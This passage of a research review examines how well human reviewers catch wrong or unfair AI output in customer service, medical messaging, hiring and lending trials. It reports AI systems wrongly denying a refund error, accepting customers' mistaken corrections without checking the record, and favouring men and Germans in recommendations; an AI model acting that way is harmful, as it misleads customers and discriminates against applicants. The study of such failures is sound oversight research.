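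*Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* discusses two remedies. The company can delay the suggestions, or it can tell customers that a person is replying and that the software only makes suggestions. The delay makes customers wait so that they will think a person is replying. That is true here, but a company with no person in the chat could create the same impression in the same way. An explanation, if true, gives customers information they can use.

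When agents on Taobao used the tool, customers wrote shorter messages, gave brief replies such as "yes" or "okay" more often, and sent fewer pictures. Ni and colleagues infer that customers had less work to do, which is plausible when the draft has correctly identified the problem. But a picture of a torn seam is also evidence, and a customer who replies "okay" to a confident diagnosis may have given up on explaining what really happened. The retrial rate gives no sign that customers were worse off on average, though it cannot show whether some of them dropped a valid claim.

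### How agents used the drafts

Human review works only if agents are willing to reject drafts, and they rejected most of them. At the software company, agents followed 38 percent of suggestions on average, and half of individual agents' monthly rates were between 23 and 50 percent. On Taobao, agents used a suggestion in 21.5 percent of chats and sent about four out of five of those suggestions unedited. They took six to eight seconds on average to accept or reject a suggestion, long enough to read a short text but not to look up a delivery date and count the days.

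Of the researchers who ran these trials, Ni and colleagues come closest to measuring d, the chance that an agent recognises a harmful reply. They compared the type of problem each suggestion implied, such as a refund or a repair, with the type the agent recorded at the end of the chat. Agents used 22.8 percent of the suggestions that matched and 19.1 percent of those that did not.

Agents turned down 81 percent of the mismatched suggestions, but they also turned down 77 percent of the matching ones. Most of the protection therefore came from ignoring the tool in general, and little came from telling good drafts from bad. The highest-rated agents were hardly more discriminating, using 19.7 percent of the matching suggestions and 15.5 percent of the mismatched ones. The lowest-rated agents used 37 percent of the mismatched suggestions.

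A mismatch is only a rough sign of error. The researchers inferred the type of problem from keywords and usually counted vague suggestions as mismatches, so some of the mismatched suggestions that agents sent may have been harmless. A suggestion that names the right type of problem can still give a false deadline. These figures therefore do not show how many errors reached customers, but they do suggest that a company should not treat a high rejection rate as evidence of careful checking.

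When agents ignore suggestions in general, they also block some faulty ones, but this protection fades. At both the software company and Taobao, agents used more suggestions over time. On Taobao, the increase came from suggestions that agents sent unchanged, while the share they edited stayed about the same. If agents come to accept nearly every draft, they will stop an error only when they notice it.

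Workload may matter too, though the evidence is mixed. At the subscription company, agents adopted more suggestions the more conversations they had already handled that day. The increase was small, about 2.7 percentage points for every 50 conversations, and the explanation in the appendices, that agents were getting tired, is a guess. In a survey of 834 Taobao agents, two-thirds said they tended to follow the tool at busy times. But in the trial's chat records, agents used it slightly less when they were serving more customers at once.

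All three tools are old. The software company's tool ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and the subscription company's supplier did not update its model during the study. Alibaba developed Taobao's tool in 2023 from its own Qwen models. Newer models may write fewer wrong drafts, but agents may also accept more of those drafts. The acceptance rates in these trials are therefore a poor guide to how agents would treat a current AI assistant. The finding that better drafts do not give an agent more authority should hold for newer models as well, because an agent's authority depends on the company's rules.

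### What fewer requests for a manager can mean

Before the rollout, customers of the software company asked to speak to a manager in about 6 percent of chats. With the tool, that share fell by almost a quarter, to roughly 4.5 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that customers had more confidence in the agent. This is a more cautious interpretation than concluding that agents were treating fewer customers badly.

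The number of requests for a manager cannot show whether the tool reduces wrongful refusals. Suppose, as an invented example, that agents handle 10,000 chats and wrongly refuse 200 customers, 100 of whom ask for a manager. Another 500 customers ask because they are impatient or dislike a correct answer. If the tool then reduces the total from 600 requests to 450, the drop could have happened in at least two ways.

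| | Before the tool | Agents make fewer wrong refusals | Wrong refusals sound more convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers wrongly refused | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Of these, ask for a manager | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Other customers who ask | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| All requests for a manager | 600 | 450 | 450 |
| Wrongly refused and never ask | 100 | 50 | 150 |

The tool halves the number of wrong refusals in the first case but prevents none in the second, where 50 more customers accept a wrong answer without having it reconsidered. The company would see the same fall in requests in both cases.

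Some evidence favours the first reading. The fall seems to have been largest among less skilled agents, who also improved most at solving problems, and the tool gave agents links to the company's own documentation. Other evidence favours the second. The overall resolution rate hardly changed, and the developer had trained the tool to prioritise empathetic replies, which can calm a customer whether or not the answer is right. Taobao's results also show that customers can become more satisfied while just as many come back with the same problem. Both explanations probably apply at the software company, but nobody measured how much each contributed.

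Measures of speed, tone and resolution in the three trials show that drafts can help new agents work faster and adopt good habits without an obvious loss of quality on average. None of the trials counted false statements, unfair refusals or pressure on customers, so these ethical failures may have decreased, stayed the same, or increased even if replies became more polite.

Counting the customers whom agents wronged would have been laborious but possible. The researchers had the text of the conversations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues already used a language model to sort chats by topic and score the agents' English. A similar program could pick out statements about deadlines, fees and entitlements, and people could check a sample of them against the company's rules and the customer's records. The sample would have to be large and include chats that ended without a complaint. If agents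 wronged 2 percent of customers without the tool and 1.5 percent with it, reviewers would need about 11,000 chats from each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

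## Field experiments in which AI replies or decides and people supervise

When an AI assistant replies to customers directly, a supervisor can correct a mistake only after she notices the chat or an alarm flags it. Taobao tested this arrangement in August 2024, a few months after its trial of drafted replies, and Wang and colleagues analysed the results. Taobao randomly chose which workers would supervise an AI assistant, so the trial gives good evidence of how the arrangement as a whole affected customers' ratings and waiting times, but much weaker evidence of what the supervisors contributed.

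### How Taobao divided the work

The trial covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. In the first two weeks of August, the workers handled every chat themselves. From 15 to 31 August, 302 of them supervised the AI assistant while also serving customers of their own, and the other 345 carried on as before. On 1 September, Alibaba gave the assistant to everyone, so there was no comparison group for effects that take longer than 17 days to appear, such as a loss of skill.

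An older, rule-based chatbot answered each customer first. If it could not resolve the problem, the platform labelled the chat as suitable or unsuitable for the AI assistant. Only standard problems counted as suitable, and they made up 5.8 percent of chats. More than half of the chats the assistant handled were about payments. About one in eight concerned after-sales problems, compared with almost half of Taobao's chats overall. A disputed return like the coat would therefore probably have gone straight to a person.

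The assistant read the order and any earlier chats to work out the problem, asked follow-up questions and proposed the solution that Taobao's standard procedures prescribe. Two algorithms raised the alarms. One checked for wording that suggested frustration or other negative emotions, and the other checked for a change in what the customer wanted, especially to a subject the assistant could not handle. An alarm transferred the chat to the supervising worker, who had to finish it. Workers had about three chats open at a time.

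An example in the paper's appendix shows one such rescue. A customer complains that her refund is about 8 percent less than she paid. The AI assistant replies that it has checked the refund and found nothing wrong. She objects, and a worker takes over, finds a service fee that the refund claim had left out, and pays it back.

Customers could also set off an alarm by questioning who or what was answering them. Wang and colleagues do not report whether Taobao told customers that they were talking to software. If it did not, a customer who asked whether she was talking to a machine could then be passed to a person and never learn that software had written the earlier replies.

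Taobao's usual pay per chat, which included a bonus for service quality, applied only to chats unsuitable for the AI assistant. For suitable chats, supervisors earned a fee based on volume alone, whether they or the assistant replied.

### Faster chats and lower ratings

Wang and colleagues compared the change in supervisors' results between the two halves of August with the change in other workers' results. In chats suitable for the AI assistant, average duration fell by 16.8 percent and the average rating fell by 0.412 points on the five-point scale. In chats the supervisors handled themselves, duration fell by 1.8 percent and ratings rose by 0.091 points.

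Across all chats, the change in ratings was too small to distinguish from chance, because the small gain applied to 94 percent of chats and the large loss to the other 6 percent. A manager who looked only at the overall average would see faster service of unchanged quality and miss that customers with standard problems were noticeably less satisfied.

The retrial rate for chats suitable for the assistant rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, but the change was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of half a point to a rise of about five points. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, the estimated rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The assistant may therefore have left slightly more problems unsolved than people did.

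### Where the lower ratings came from

Workers took over 65 percent of the chats that the AI assistant started, so the assistant finished only about 2 percent of all chats on its own. Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 of the assistant's chats by whether and why a person had taken over. They matched each one on twelve characteristics with a chat that a worker outside the supervised group had handled from start to finish. These characteristics included the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's past performance, and how upset and urgent the customer's first message sounded.

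| What happened in the chat | Chats | Share | Duration | Retrial rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation: an alarm detected a request beyond the assistant's abilities | 4,879 | 44.1% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Emotional escalation: an alarm detected frustration or doubt | 954 | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Human-initiated escalation: the worker took over without an alarm | 1,362 | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
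| No escalation: the assistant finished the chat | 3,874 | 35.0% | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |

The last three columns show the difference from the matched chats. The paper gives other percentages for duration because it treats estimates on a logarithmic scale as if they were percentages. This makes little difference to small effects but turns a reduction of 48 percent into one of 64.6 percent. (An exact conversion would also change the overall reduction of 16.8 percent to 15.5 percent.)

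Multiplying each type's effect on ratings by its share of chats shows how much it contributed to the overall fall. With the technical effect counted as zero, because it was statistically indistinguishable from zero, the sum is:

0.441 × 0 + 0.086 × (−0.928) + 0.123 × (−0.524) + 0.350 × (−0.858) ≈ −0.44

This is close to the fall of 0.412 points that the main analysis found by a different method. Chats that no person entered account for −0.30 of the total, about two-thirds. Emotional escalations had the largest effect per chat, but they were rare and account for less than a fifth of the total. Even if supervisors had handled every emotional escalation perfectly, most of the fall in ratings would have remained. The time savings also came entirely from chats that no person entered, since every type of escalated chat took longer than chats a person handled from the start.

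Customers rated only 17 percent of chats, and frustrated customers were more likely to leave a rating. Among emotional escalations and their matched chats, 23 percent have a rating, compared with 15 to 17 percent for the other types. Weighting the effects by the number of ratings instead of chats only slightly lowers the contribution of the chats that no person entered, from 68 to 62 percent. No weighting can show whether customers who left no rating were more or less satisfied than those who did.

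Customers served only by the assistant came back no more often than those served by people, so Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked the way it communicated. This is plausible, but the retrial rate leaves out customers who accepted a wrong answer or gave up. The short duration of the chats is also ambiguous, since a chat can end quickly when replies are instant or when the customer leaves. The researchers used a language model to grade how helpful the workers were after they took over, but did not grade whether the assistant's answers were correct. Grading those answers would have helped to separate an unpleasant manner from a wrongful refusal.

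### Why the figures do not isolate the rescue

Co-author Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu calls the workers' limited success with very upset customers the paper's key finding in an article by Tuck School of Business. The comparison behind this finding cannot show how much the workers' intervention helped. Taobao randomly assigned workers to the two groups, but it did not randomly assign chats to types of escalation. A chat became an emotional escalation because it had already gone badly, while its matched chat only had to start with a similar first message, so the matching does not account for anger that the AI assistant caused later.

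Suppose, for example, that customers with a certain kind of request give an average rating of 3.6 when a person serves them throughout. The AI assistant frustrates some of them so much that they would give 2.0 if it continued, but a worker takes over and they give 2.7. The comparison shows a loss of 0.9 points, even though the worker raised the rating by 0.7. It would show the same loss if these customers would have given 2.7 without her and she had achieved nothing. The loss attributed to the AI assistant and its supervisor together also includes low ratings from customers who would have become angry with a human agent too, perhaps because they disliked the company's rules.

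This selection favours the assistant in chats without an escalation, because the algorithms and the workers had already removed the chats that visibly went wrong, while the matched group still includes difficult conversations. The assistant nevertheless received much lower ratings, so its true shortfall in such chats may be greater than 0.86 points.

Many technical escalations were probably not serious failures. When a customer starts with a payment question and then asks about something else, she needs a different kind of help, and the software transfers her to a person as intended. The unchanged ratings suggest that such transfers need not annoy customers. They are weaker evidence of whether a person can undo harm, because in many of these chats the assistant may not have caused any.

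Taobao could measure the value of an early takeover by randomising its timing. When the algorithm detected frustration, it would transfer a random half of the chats to a human agent immediately and the other half a few messages later. To measure the full effect of a takeover, the company would have to leave some frustrated customers with the AI assistant until the end of the chat, knowingly withholding help from people who appear to need it.

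### Why workers did less for frustrated customers

Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional escalation, compared with about 10 after the other types. According to the language model that graded their messages, they also asked for less information and offered less useful solutions. It rated them as proactive in 44 percent of these chats, compared with 57 or 58 percent of the others. They showed about as much empathy as in the other chats.

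Wang and colleagues explain this as learned helplessness, the passivity that sets in when people come to believe their actions make no difference. On this account, a worker who takes over a conversation with an angry customer expects to fail and so makes less effort.

But the differences in effort are small, and one fewer message is unlikely to explain a drop of almost a full rating point. Workers wrote 43 percent of the exchanges in emotionally escalated chats, compared with 65 percent after technical escalations, mainly because the AI assistant had been in the chat longer before they took over. The number of exchanges after the takeover was similar, at 5.1 and 5.5. A worker who joins late may also have fewer questions to ask because the customer has already explained the problem.

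The trial also gave workers little opportunity to learn helplessness, since it produced 972 emotional escalations before matching, or about three per supervisor. The workers had about a year's experience on average, so if they felt helpless, they had probably learned it from angry customers in earlier work.

Pay is another possible explanation. A supervisor earned as much for a hasty rescue of an AI-handled chat as for a careful one, and a careful rescue took time away from other chats that carried a quality bonus. Pay alone does not explain why workers made more effort after technical escalations, where the payment was the same. But pay and pessimism can reinforce each other, because a worker who expects a bad rating whatever she does, and loses no money by it, has little reason to try. Both make it less likely that someone who recognises a problem will correct it, which is one of the conditions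 for a working check.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If pay is the main cause, a bonus for successful rescues should increase effort. If workers believe that nothing they do will help, a bonus may change little until training or earlier takeovers give them some success. Taobao could test this by offering the bonus to a random half of the supervisors. Lu recommends training, incentives and recognition for people who do this work, which would address both causes but could not show which mattered more.

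### A takeover on a fixed day

A trial in debt collection avoids part of the selection problem because people took over from the AI on a fixed day. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese online lender that telephones borrowers who have missed a payment. Each month, the company randomly selected 10 percent of newly overdue debts above 300 yuan (about 42 US dollars). For half of these debts, AI callers made the calls until people took over on the sixth day. For the other half, people made all the calls.

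By the fifth day, the company had recovered 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount from borrowers the AI had called. After people took over, the gap shrank to 2 points by the tenth day and 0.8 points by the thirtieth, then barely narrowed over the next eleven months. Borrowers who had first heard from the AI were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of the following twelve monthly payments.

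In this trial, people made up most of the AI's shortfall, but not all of it. Their performance pay depended on how much they collected, unlike the pay of Taobao's supervisors for AI-handled chats. That fits the view that rewards affect effort, but the lender did not randomise pay and the two tasks differ in many other ways. Many of the borrowers may have been reluctant to pay but not angry at the AI, which would make them easier to win over than Taobao's frustrated customers. The technology is also old, since the AI callers' largest measured improvement came in late 2021.

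The trial measures success from the lender's side. Human callers obtained more promises to pay, and borrowers were more likely to keep them. Callers warned borrowers about the consequences of not paying and could suggest that they ask their families for help. A borrower who forgot a payment benefits from a clear reminder that saves her late fees, but one who needs the money for rent may be better off with a less persuasive caller. When a company's aim conflicts with a customer's interests, a human agent can do her more harm than a machine because the human is more effective.

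### Whether earlier intervention is better

On Taobao, emotional alarms usually came late in the chat, after negative feeling had built up. Technical alarms came much earlier, as did takeovers that workers began on their own initiative. Wang and colleagues conclude that workers should step in sooner, while they still see the conversation as recoverable.

The retrial rates are the best evidence for this. They rose by 6 percentage points after emotional escalations and fell by 3.2 points when workers took over on their own initiative, a difference too large to be due to chance. The ratings are weaker evidence. They fell less after human-initiated takeovers, by 0.52 instead of 0.93 points, but the published margins of error are wide enough that this gap could be due to chance. Workers also chose which chats to enter, and they may have chosen problems they knew how to solve.

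Timing can't be the whole explanation either, because ratings fell by half a point after early takeovers by workers but didn't fall after early technical alarms. Workers initiated some takeovers in response to signs of frustration, so those customers may already have been unhappy.

Taobao could make the emotional alarm more sensitive so that it goes off earlier, but this would also cause more false alarms. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many extra takeovers it takes to prevent one bad outcome.

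### Specialised and mixed roles

A company can have a separate team supervise AI chats, or it can have the same people supervise AI chats and serve customers directly. Taobao tested only the second arrangement. Wang and colleagues argue that a separate team might notice frustration sooner and respond more willingly, but would lose touch with ordinary customer problems and could be exhausted by constantly dealing with angry people.

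Going by the trial's figures, about 0.5 percent of a mixed worker's chats would be emotional escalations, compared with 13 percent for a specialist who only took over chats from the AI assistant. Specialists would also have no easy cases in between to give them a rest.

A telemarketing trial suggests that such a workload affects people unequally. In the trial, described in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), an AI chatbot helped some of 40 sales agents, who together dealt with 3,144 customers. The chatbot filtered out uninterested customers and left the agents with the more difficult conversations. Skilled agents benefited most, while less skilled agents needed more time. In the drafting trials, by contrast, the AI's suggestions mainly helped beginners. A company that moves from drafting to supervision may therefore need more experienced staff.

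The main argument for mixed roles is that Taobao's supervisors did better with the customers they served themselves. Wang and colleagues believe that the AI assistant freed some of the supervisors' attention. While serving these customers, supervisors switched to other conversations slightly less often and spent about six seconds less away from each customer. These changes were small, and the assistant finished only about 2 percent of chats by itself, so freed attention may not explain the whole gain in ratings. Pay could also have contributed, because only the chats that supervisors handled themselves carried a quality bonus. A supervisor could raise her income by concentrating on those chats, even if the assistant's chats got less of her attention.

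### What better models would and would not change

Alibaba developed this AI assistant in May 2024, and a current one would probably get better results. It could handle more changes of subject, which would reduce technical escalations. It might also write in a style customers prefer, which would reduce the largest source of the fall in ratings. If it recognised frustration earlier, workers could take over before a conversation went badly wrong.

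Newer assistants still have trouble judging when to bring in a person. In *PersonaChatBench*, assistants often transfer simulated customers who keep talking after a decision. Where a transfer was possible, 31.2 percent of conversations with one such type of customer ended in one, compared with 3.8 percent for a neutral customer. Graders judged 152 of those 179 transfers to be wrong.

In the same test, some simulated customers begin to doubt a fact they have stated, and the assistant should then check the record. When the company's written policy already required this check, the assistants met the customer's need in 85.7 percent of conversations. When it did not, they did so in only 25.7 percent, because they accepted the customer's correction without checking. The coat customer, for example, might say that perhaps she had counted the days wrongly. If the assistant simply agreed, she would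 lose 140 euros without becoming frustrated. An explicit rule to check the record therefore seems to help in such cases, whether or not anyone is supervising.

Other results of the Taobao trial depend on how the company organised its workers. A better model would not by itself change how much they earn for handling an escalated chat carefully, how many chats they have open or which solutions the standard procedures let them offer. It could make some of these problems worse, because if the assistant handled all the simple cases, the remaining escalations would be harder and workers might become more pessimistic about them. Similarly, in the debt collection trial, an improved AI recovered 3 percentage points more in the first five days, but people recovered 3 points less on the sixth because the remaining borrowers were harder to persuade.

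It is uncertain whether customers would still give a better assistant lower ratings, because some may have objected to the assistant's mistakes and others to talking to a machine at all. Future trials could at least make clear whether customers know they are talking to an AI. In *Selling in the Wild* (2026), which compares an AI sales assistant with 59 human chat workers on 20 websites, the assistant's greeting says that it is an AI. The researchers also decided in advance that, for the assistant's performance to be acceptable, the trial must rule out a loss of more than a tenth in sales conversions. A customer service trial could set a similar limit for wrongful refusals, which would force the company to decide how many it is willing to accept and to count them.

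### When AI decides about refunds

An AI system can also decide how much money a customer gets back, which is the decision that matters most to her. *When AI Decides*, by Fang, Wu and colleagues, describes a randomised trial with nearly one million customers of a large international shopping platform. Under the usual procedure, customers had to return a product to get a full refund. In the trial, an AI system offered some of them a partial refund and let them keep the product. Such systems can assess several kinds of evidence together, such as a written complaint and photographs.

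The platform paid out more in refunds but saved on processing, and customers with access to the AI's offers bought more afterwards. Overall, the policy increased profits. Some customers also seemed to adapt their claims to get more out of the policy.

Compared with the Taobao trial, this trial provides little evidence about human supervision. Customers in the two groups dealt with different decision-makers and also received different offers. Human agents could have offered partial refunds too, and customers might have liked those just as much. The trial therefore tests a refund policy that AI makes cheap to run, and it cannot show whether the AI judges claims more accurately or more fairly than a person.

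The policy may well suit many customers. Suppose the coat has a small tear, and the AI offers the customer 50 euros if she keeps it. If she can see that she can still return it for the full 140 euros, the offer gives her another choice and may save her a trip to the post office. If the screen suggests that 50 euros is all she can get, the company has misled her. She might accept and shop there again in either case, so higher sales are not evidence that customers understood their options. An AI system that learned which customers accept low offers could also pay less to those who complain less, even when their claims are identical.

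Having a person approve every offer would use up much of the saving. The platform could instead have people hear appeals and check a random sample of offers, including those that customers accepted. Reviewers would need to compare similar claims, because an unfair offer can look reasonable on its own.

Faked evidence makes this review harder. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, point out that online dispute procedures rely on digital evidence showing the goods as they really are. Customers can now use generative AI to fake a picture of damage, which may deceive a human reviewer as easily as the software. If the company responds by demanding more proof from everyone, honest customers have to do more to get their refunds.

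Refunds that are too easy to get can also harm sellers. In April 2025, Taobao, JD.com and other Chinese platforms scaled back a policy that let buyers get their money back and keep the product. TechNode's *China's e-commerce giants dial back no-return refunds amid merchant backlash* (2025) reports that merchants complained that the platforms granted these refunds without properly investigating the claims. If a platform protects buyers by having people review only refusals, nobody checks the refunds that sellers consider unjustified.

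The researchers' links to the companies also affect how much weight to give these trials. One of the five researchers behind the Taobao study works for Alibaba. Three of the four who ran the refund trial also worked on *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), a set of experiments at an online retailer. In that paper, two of them disclosed that they had been consultants to the partner platform during the project, and the third disclosed that he had been its employee. Such links are often the only way to get data on this scale, and they do not make the results wrong. But a company that provides the data can influence which outcomes researchers measure, and it has more reason to record sales and handling times than refunds it wrongly refused.

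## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong or unfair AI output

The field trials could not show how many wrong replies human agents let through, because nobody had established which replies were wrong. In a controlled experiment, researchers can plant errors in AI output and count how many the reviewers find. The share they find estimates d, the chance that a person recognises the harm in a reply she sees. The worked example above assumed that d was 0.7, but the experiment closest to customer service found about half that.

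### Doctors checking drafts with planted errors

Some health systems now use AI to draft doctors' replies to messages that patients send through an online portal. The doctor's task then resembles that of a customer service agent who works from AI drafts.

Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this task with 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained a serious error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the last mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

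PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty AI drafts they reviewed. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35 and 45 percent sent the faulty drafts unedited.

If seven to nine physicians sent a given faulty draft unedited and 13 to 15 left its error in place, then four to eight edited the draft but missed the error. A company that counts its staff's edited drafts as checked would likewise include some whose errors the staff had missed.

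These results put d at about one-third. In the worked example, lowering d from 0.7 to one-third cuts the number of corrected replies from 672 to 320.

The estimate is rough. With 20 physicians, the catch rate for any single error has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, and four errors are a small sample of what can go wrong. The physicians may also have been less careful because they knew no real patient would suffer. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and if errors are harder to catch when they are rare, the physicians had an easier task than someone whose AI assistant is wrong once in fifty replies.

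Two of the errors were omissions. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, explains that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. Only five physicians noticed the missed ketoacidosis. But at least 13 overlooked the misspelt medicine, which was visible in the text, so they did not do much better with visible errors.

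Review can work well when the reviewer already knows what the text should contain. *For the record* cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent when people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. In simulations of newer note-writing systems, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. A clinician checking a note of her own consultation can compare it with her memory. A human agent has a similar advantage if she has talked to the customer from the start, but not if she takes over the chat halfway through.

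Doctors using these tools in practice seem more sceptical than those in the simulation. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, doctors in real pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports on an analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, in which drafts often missed clinical context and could add to the doctor's work. This evidence suggests that doctors do not routinely send whatever the software writes. It does not show that they catch dangerous errors, because a doctor can edit a draft for tone or length and leave its advice unchanged.

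### Recruiters and bankers overseeing a biased AI

A discriminatory recommendation, unlike a misspelt medicine name, can look sensible until someone compares it with others. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment on whether professionals correct such recommendations. The researchers ran it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service.

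The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each added up numbers for five minutes and then played a game in which a loan tripled in value and the borrower chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models on the results to predict who would work fast or repay generously. A "fair" version ignored gender and nationality. A "generic" version used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

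In the main experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. A third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. The AI graded every applicant overall and on each characteristic it considered relevant, so users of the generic version could see if it scored a man higher for being a man. The researchers also told these users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

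The professionals did not correct the bias. They followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if they had ignored the AI. But they followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, so their scepticism had nothing to do with discrimination. An influence of this size also matters across many decisions. If the AI strongly prefers the man in 1,000 pairs of equally good applicants, and people who would otherwise choose evenly follow it 55 percent of the time, they will pick 550 men and 450 women without any single choice looking wrong.

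The professionals were biased too, favouring women and Germans when they worked without AI. The fair AI removed the advantage for women, but German professionals remained biased against Italians. The generic AI reduced Italians' chances. Professionals who had said beforehand that they preferred a certain gender or nationality acted on that preference about as much with either AI as without one.

The researchers' two publications differ on how the generic AI affected gender bias. The conference paper reports that it turned a bias against men into one against women. The longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), finds in its detailed analysis that gender bias fell overall, because the AI's preference for men offset the professionals' preference for women. It finds a reversal mainly among male professionals. The harm to women is therefore less certain than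 the harm to Italians, but in both accounts the AI moved choices towards men and the people overseeing it did not stop this.

Despite the warning, professionals who had the generic AI rated it no less fair than the others rated the fair version. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. A company therefore learns little by asking its reviewers how carefully they check. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed healthcare professionals about their checking but did not compare their answers with what they actually did. They said they verified an average of 70 percent of AI-written documents line by line, and those who trusted the AI more reported checking less.

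Financial incentives may explain part of the result, because the professionals earned more when the applicants they chose performed well but nothing extra for being fair. The generic AI was also more accurate, at 91.7 percent in the lending task compared with 84.5 percent for the fair version. The 13 participants interviewed afterwards generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Paying people for fair choices might have changed their behaviour, but contact centres do not usually do that either.

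Overriding the AI so often also lowered repayments in the lending task. Professionals with the generic AI received an average of about 110 points on a loan of 100, and would have received about 120 if they had followed every recommendation. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment with a similar result, in which a human in the loop made people more willing to adopt automated decisions but made those decisions less accurate. This gives some support to Green's worry that a person's presence reassures people more than it should.

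### Telling good from bad, and being ready to object

A reviewer can let errors through because she can't tell good output from bad, or because she can but seldom objects. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes separating these causes with signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out faint signals from noise. In its terms, sensitivity is the ability to tell good output from bad, and response bias is the tendency to report an error given a certain amount of evidence.

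Measuring them takes two numbers. Let H be the share of bad drafts a reviewer objects to and F the share of good drafts she objects to. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, higher shares become positive and lower shares negative. Then:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- threshold for objecting: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A reviewer who objects equally often to good and bad drafts has a d′ of zero. A positive c means that she is reluctant to object, and a negative c that she objects readily. (The symbol d′ is customary and differs from the d in the earlier formula, which corresponds to H.)

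| Reviewer | Bad drafts objected to | Good drafts objected to | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able but reluctant (invented) | 33% | 5% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Barely able to tell (invented) | 33% | 30% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Taobao's agents in the drafting trial | 81% | 77% | 0.1 | −0.8 |

The Taobao row uses the shares of mismatched and matching suggestions that agents left unused, and treats each unused suggestion as an objection. The physicians who caught a third of the errors could resemble either of the first two rows, because a catch rate alone does not distinguish those rows.

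The remedy depends on this difference. A manager can urge the reluctant reviewer to object more often. If her sensitivity stays at 1.2 and her threshold drops to zero, she catches about 73 percent of bad drafts instead of 33, but she also objects to 27 percent of good ones instead of 5. If she reads 60 drafts a day and 2 percent are harmful, she catches one more error every two days and needlessly reworks 13 more good drafts a day, or about 28 for each additional error she catches. That may be worthwhile if a missed error costs a customer 140 euros and reworking a draft takes a minute. The same instruction would make the second reviewer reject more drafts almost at random.

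The way a screen presents AI output can change how much evidence people demand without anyone noticing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that recommends an answer with AI that presents evidence on a hypothesis. People can be equally accurate overall with both, yet miss more errors with one design and raise more false alarms with the other. Expertise in the subject did not protect people from this effect. A company that tracks only accuracy counts a wrongly refused refund the same as a wrongly granted one, though the two are very different for the customer.

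Unfairness is harder to test for than a factual error such as a false deadline, because someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count what reviewers miss. Suppose an AI assistant refuses refunds for damaged goods unless the customer sends a photograph. The rule is the same for everyone, but if older customers send photographs less often, the assistant refuses more of their valid claims. Two reviewers with equally good judgement could disagree about whether to object, depending on which standard they apply. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises a related problem in hiring, where it is unclear whether a person overseeing an AI system must accept its provider's interpretation of fairness. A company that asks its staff to prevent unfair treatment should therefore tell them which differences in outcome count as unfair.

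### Attempts to improve detection

Explaining how the AI works is the easiest remedy for companies to add, but the results are discouraging. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even when they used the algorithm repeatedly and were given an explanation of it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals were warned and saw which characteristics raised or lowered each grade, but they still did not treat the discriminatory AI differently. Every participant with AI support got such an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

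Expert knowledge gives only partial protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. The patient-message simulation also involved practising doctors, who were answering common questions. The failures above are not inevitable, though. *The Parliament Magazine* mentions child welfare professionals in the United Kingdom who corrected faulty algorithmic advice.

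The clearest improvement in the Joint Research Centre's experiment came from changing the AI to leave out gender and nationality. This removed the gender bias from the final choices without anyone having to spot a biased recommendation. It also lowered predictive accuracy by about seven percentage points, and it did not reduce the nationality bias that people introduced themselves.

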